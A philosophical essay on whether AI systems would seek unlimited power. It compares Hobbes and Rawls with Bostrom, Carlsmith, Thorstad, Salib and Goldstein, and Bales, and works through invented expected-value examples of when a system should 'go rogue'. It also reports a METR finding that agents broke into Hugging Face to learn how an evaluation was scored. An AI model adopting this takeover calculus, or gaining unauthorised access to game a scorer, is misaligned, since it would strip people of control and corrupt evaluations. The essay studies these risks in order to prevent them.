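Hobbes argues that people keep wanting more because they have rivals. A farmer content with ten acres would stop at ten if he had no neighbours to fear. Bostrom rejects a similar argument about machines. People gather far more than they need to live, he says, much of it for status, friends, mates and influence. One might therefore expect a superintelligence with no society to compete in to stop at a modest level, such as enough computers to run its own mind and a virtual world. Bostrom calls this expectation "entirely unwarranted",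 for two reasons.

First, technology creates new uses for things. A medieval farmer had no use for uranium. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster thought, new living beings, backup copies and defences, and these projects could easily use up more than one planet. Second, getting more would become easier. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, so an agent that can make one needs only one launch to get a growing fleet. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to work out better ways of running the planet and to strengthen its defences.

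In a note, Bostrom answers the objection that an impatient agent would lose interest in launching probes. An agent that cares less about the far future gives little weight today to what it would gain from a probe launched in 100 million years, but it also gives little weight to the resources that launch would use, so the launch is about as worthwhile as before. However, the agent must still wait between spending resources on a probe and using what it finds, and Bostrom allows elsewhere that a very impatient agent might not invest.

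Defending the planet is similar to Hobbes's reason for wanting more power, although doubt about its safety is enough to motivate Bostrom's agent, even without an actual enemy. Without rivals, however, Hobbes's modest farmer no longer needs to seek more power, while Bostrom's agent has fewer obstacles to expansion. Bostrom thinks that competition between agents of similar power may even lead them to accumulate less, since gaining more may not be worth it and latecomers may find that others have already taken everything. He adds that nobody yet fully understands how superintelligent agents would behave if they were unsure whether others like them existed.

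### Goals that an agent can finish

Bostrom also applies the argument to an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as nothing else it could do was worth more.

Whether the agent ever has a reason to stop checking depends on that condition. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of some mistake in the clips, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. If checking has no downside, another check is always worthwhile. But if each check has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the clips, the agent should stop after four. The fourth check adds nine in a million to the chance of success, while a fifth would add only nine in ten million, which is less than the risk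 of ruining the clips.

The kind of goal an agent has matters more when getting resources is dangerous. In another invented example, an agent has 1 unit of resources and can try to seize a million, but if it fails, it ends up with nothing of value.

| Goal | Value with 1 unit | Value with a million units | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 good paperclips, already 99.9% certain | 0.999 | 1 | 99.9% |
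| A goal with diminishing returns | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| As many paperclips as possible | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The agent that wants 32 paperclips should not try for the million unless it is almost sure to get them, because it has nearly everything it wants. The agent that wants as many as possible should risk everything for a chance of little more than one in a million. If success were certain and required giving up nothing, all three would take the million. So Bostrom is right that a very wide range of goals could lead to unlimited acquisition, but for many of them this holds only when acquisition is safe and requires giving up little. He makes the claim about what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals or opposition, which might meet both conditions.

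Bostrom lists several reasons why even a singleton might not develop a technology. It may have no use for the technology, may value doing without it, or may have promised not to develop it. It might also worry about its own stability, as a world government might avoid inventions that would help rebels.

Goals without a limit are also dangerous because they can outweigh an agent's concern for people. Thorstad describes two kinds of misaligned agent that could support the catastrophic claim. One cares far too little about people losing control of their future. The other does care, but could get enough of something else to outweigh that loss. Thorstad calls this second case rapid swamping. For example, an agent might count human disempowerment as a loss of a million and each paperclip as a gain of one. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it will disempower people to get a million and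 one of them, but if it wants only 32, paperclips can never outweigh the loss.

Rawls thinks a society can have enough wealth. In section 44 of *A Theory of Justice*, on how much each generation should save for the next, he says that a just society need not be rich. In his view, people want meaningful work in free association with others, which does not require great wealth. Beyond some point, wealth is more likely to be "a positive hindrance", a distraction at best and a temptation to indulgence and emptiness at worst. The purpose of saving is to establish and preserve just institutions, so once they are secure, a generation no longer has to add to what it inherited.

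This seems to conflict with his assumption that the parties prefer more wealth to less. He defends that assumption by saying that people can decline wealth. But people who give their share away still live in a rich society, and if great wealth makes a society worse, they have to live with the result.

### Hobbes's sovereign

Hobbes thinks people can escape the state of nature because they are roughly equal and afraid of death. Since nobody is strong enough to feel safe, everyone has something to gain from peace. He argues that each person should give up the right to take whatever they can, and keep only as much liberty against others as they would allow others against themselves. This applies only if others do the same, because anyone who gave up this right alone would be exposed to attack.

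Hobbes writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". People therefore agree with one another to hand their strength to one man or assembly, which can make the punishment for breaking an agreement greater than the gain. The sovereign does not have to make anyone less ambitious, because people no longer gain by attacking their neighbours. Modest people no longer have to strike first, since they can expect the others to keep the peace.

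This solution depends heavily on equality. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes replies to a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break agreements whenever doing so pays. Hobbes argues that nobody can survive a war of all against all without allies, and that someone who breaks agreements can find allies only if they misjudge him. This argument would not apply to an agent that could defend itself alone.

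In chapter 31 of Leviathan, where he explains God's right to rule, Hobbes considers an agent too strong for others to resist. He says people set up sovereigns because none of them could rule the rest by force. If there had been a man "of power irresistible", there would have been no reason why he should not rule everyone at his own discretion. An AI system far stronger than people would be in that man's position, and Hobbes's argument gives it no reason to accept a sovereign.

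Hobbes argues in chapter 19 of *Leviathan* that a monarch's riches, power and honour come from those of his subjects, so a king has an interest in their being rich and strong. Kings have this interest because their power consists largely of other people's obedience. A machine that got its power from matter and energy might still rule well, but it would not need prosperous subjects.

Hobbes's solution works better for many AI systems of similar strength, since each could damage the others and might accept a common enforcer. However, the enforcer could not rely on fear of death. A chess robot with copies elsewhere might still achieve its goal after being switched off, so the enforcer would have to threaten that goal. An agreement among AI systems also need not protect people. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that had reason to fear one another agreed on rules for claiming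 territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part.

In his Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Escaping the State of Nature*, William Long (2019) gave simple learning programs a Hobbesian sovereign. Four programs moved around a 16-square grid, where each could farm its own territory or invade another's. An invader gained 10 points and its victim lost 25. Ordinary learning programs kept invading one another, and their scores improved only slowly and unsteadily. Long then let each program learn from the others' moves as well as its own, and held regular votes on whether to defer to a sovereign. If a majority voted to defer, all four received a bonus but had to stay on their own land until the next vote. In three runs of 250,000 steps, invasions fell to zero.

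The experiment is an early illustration of Hobbes's idea but only weak evidence for it. The programs did not have to create a sovereign or make it strong enough to enforce the peace, because Long had written the binding vote and the bonus into the rules. He had also made the four programs equal, a condition that a much stronger system would not meet.

### Rawls's sense of justice

Rawls, like Hobbes, sees a need for a sovereign, but he expects it to use less force. In section 38 of *A Theory of Justice*, he says that even people who share a sense of justice may doubt whether others are doing their part. Public penalties remove that doubt, so a coercive sovereign is probably always necessary. He calls this "Hobbes's thesis". In a just society, though, he thinks the penalties would be mild and the authorities might never need to impose them, because most citizens would want to keep to fair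 terms anyway.

A person with a sense of justice keeps fair terms even when breaking them would be safe and profitable. That is why Thorstad would not rob the bank. This limit does not depend on anyone being weak, so it could restrain a single AI system far stronger than people, which Hobbes's limit could not do. But the system would need to have a sense of justice. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls distinguishes being rational, which is pursuing one's own ends well, from being reasonable, which includes being willing to propose fair terms and keep them if others do. He denies that one can derive the reasonable from the rational. If he is right, making a system better at achieving its goals will not by itself make it fair.

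Rawls's account of how a sense of justice develops is also about human beings. Children come to love parents who plainly love them, members of a group come to trust others who do their share, and citizens become attached to institutions that have benefited them and those they care about. He traces these attachments to a tendency to reciprocate. His account gives no reason to think that training would produce the same tendency in a machine.

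Thorstad is more optimistic. He thinks a superintelligence could conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity, even if its capacity for moral learning and its training data were far from perfect. It might well conclude this, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a system that understands what morality requires and does not care. Thorstad's argument therefore also requires that training shape what the system wants.

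Rawls, too, assumes some equality. He says questions of justice arise when, among other conditions, people have comparable powers, so that none of them can dominate the rest. He is describing the people his theory is for, and does not say that a stronger being would owe the others nothing. Several AI systems of similar strength would meet Rawls's condition among themselves. Whether their fair terms included people would depend on whether the systems regarded people as parties to the agreement.

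### What an agent has to weigh

In an essay from his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when seeking power would be rational for an AI system all things considered. An agent may have some reason to seek power but a stronger reason not to. Carlsmith says that people often leave the idea of instrumental convergence vague, and that he did so in earlier work.

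An AI system will seek power only if it plans, carries out its plans and considers ways of gaining power that its designers did not intend. It must also care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. Carlsmith notes that a system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to break into other computers and use them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents seemed to have attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked. This fits the idea that AI systems seek access as a means to a task, but it is evidence about one evaluation, not about most goals.

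If those conditions hold, the system has to compare its best plan for seizing power, which Carlsmith calls going rogue, with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of success, but if she succeeds she will have to move abroad and live under another name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad getting caught would be, and how much she likes her present life.

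Suppose she values her present life at 5, the money at 10 and failure at −20, and that lying and stealing would take 3 off the value of success. Success is then worth 7, and an even chance of success or failure is worth −6.5, so she should stay at her job. She should steal only if her chance of success is above about 93 per cent. If she valued her present life at 8, she should not steal even if she were certain to succeed. Thorstad's refusal to rob the bank is like this last case, since a better chance of escape would not change his mind.

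Carlsmith says the classic argument for AI takeover removes most of these considerations by assuming a system so far ahead that it could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such a system need not worry about failure. If it dislikes some methods, such as killing, it can probably find another that it does not mind. Whether it takes over then depends only on whether it prefers controlling the world to its best alternative, and even a slight preference would be enough.

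This works well against scruples about methods but less well against an objection to the result. An employee who hates lying might find an honest-looking way to take the money, but if she objects to the company losing it, no method will help. Similarly, a system that wanted people to keep control of their own future would find no acceptable way to take it from them, however many ways it had. In Carlsmith's terms, such a system would place a low value on the pay-out.

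Carlsmith therefore sees two ways to prevent a takeover, by shaping what a system wants and by shaping what it can do. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult. Hobbes relies mostly on making wrongdoing difficult, while Rawls gives much more weight to moral education. Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI focus too much on extremes, such as a system that people could trust with any amount of power, or restrictions that would hold however bad a system's motives were.

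Carlsmith does not think the first superintelligence would necessarily have such an advantage. Many slightly weaker systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the new one. But the weaker systems might cooperate with it, or each might stop obeying people for its own reasons. He expects that, by default, people will come to depend on some combination of successfully restricting AI systems and those systems choosing not to seize power when they could.

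### Making peace worth more

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and AI systems with incompatible goals will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does. To change this, they propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. The two sides could then make many small trades, and both would have more to gain from continuing to trade than from war. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to suffer needless harm would change little by itself.

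How well this works depends on how long the trade lasts. Suppose an AI system would gain 20 by seizing everything now, or 3 a year by trading, and that it values each year's gain at 90 per cent of the previous year's. Trading forever is worth 30, so peace is better. But if the system expects to need nothing from people after five years, trade is worth only about 12, and attacking is better. The proposal therefore looks most useful for systems strong enough to be dangerous that still need people for something.

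The rights would also need a power to enforce them, as Hobbes says covenants do. A contract gives an AI system little reason to keep the peace if a government can cancel the contract by switching the system off, and it gives people little protection if no court can make the system comply. Property rights would change how a system gets resources but would not limit how much it could own, so a system with a limitless goal might keep buying until it owned most of what there was.

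### Whether AI power must disempower people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks whether people must then lose theirs. He distinguishes power to do things from power over others. If one agent has illegitimate power over another, the other is worse off by definition. But a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains the power to do many things, and so do the patients. Instrumental convergence is about power to do things, so it does not by itself show that people will lose power. Hobbes's definition in *Leviathan* is also about power to do things, while his earlier one compared people's power with that of their rivals.

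Bales finds two better arguments. In one, AI systems seek power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. This requires systems in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to control people but weak enough to need or fear them. Even then, force may not be the best method, because people might retaliate or ally with other AI systems, and trade might get the system what it wants more easily. In the other argument, AI systems take the resources that people live on without needing to control people, so no Goldilocks zone is required. A system with nothing to fear from people would not have Hobbes's reason for subduing them, but it could still have Bostrom's reason for wanting the matter and energy around them.

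How much people would lose depends largely on the scope of the systems' goals. Bales contrasts a program that must advise on one stock trade within the next minute with a program that wants to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means. The first program would have little use for a whole planet's resources. He thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have goals of the second kind, and he considers the arguments for the most radical forms of disempowerment still speculative.

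People could also lose one kind of power and keep another. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources, perhaps because they have weapons that make an attack too risky, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation of their own. No one rules these people and they can live good lives, but they have a say in almost nothing that happens from then on. Bales does not settle whether they would count as disempowered.
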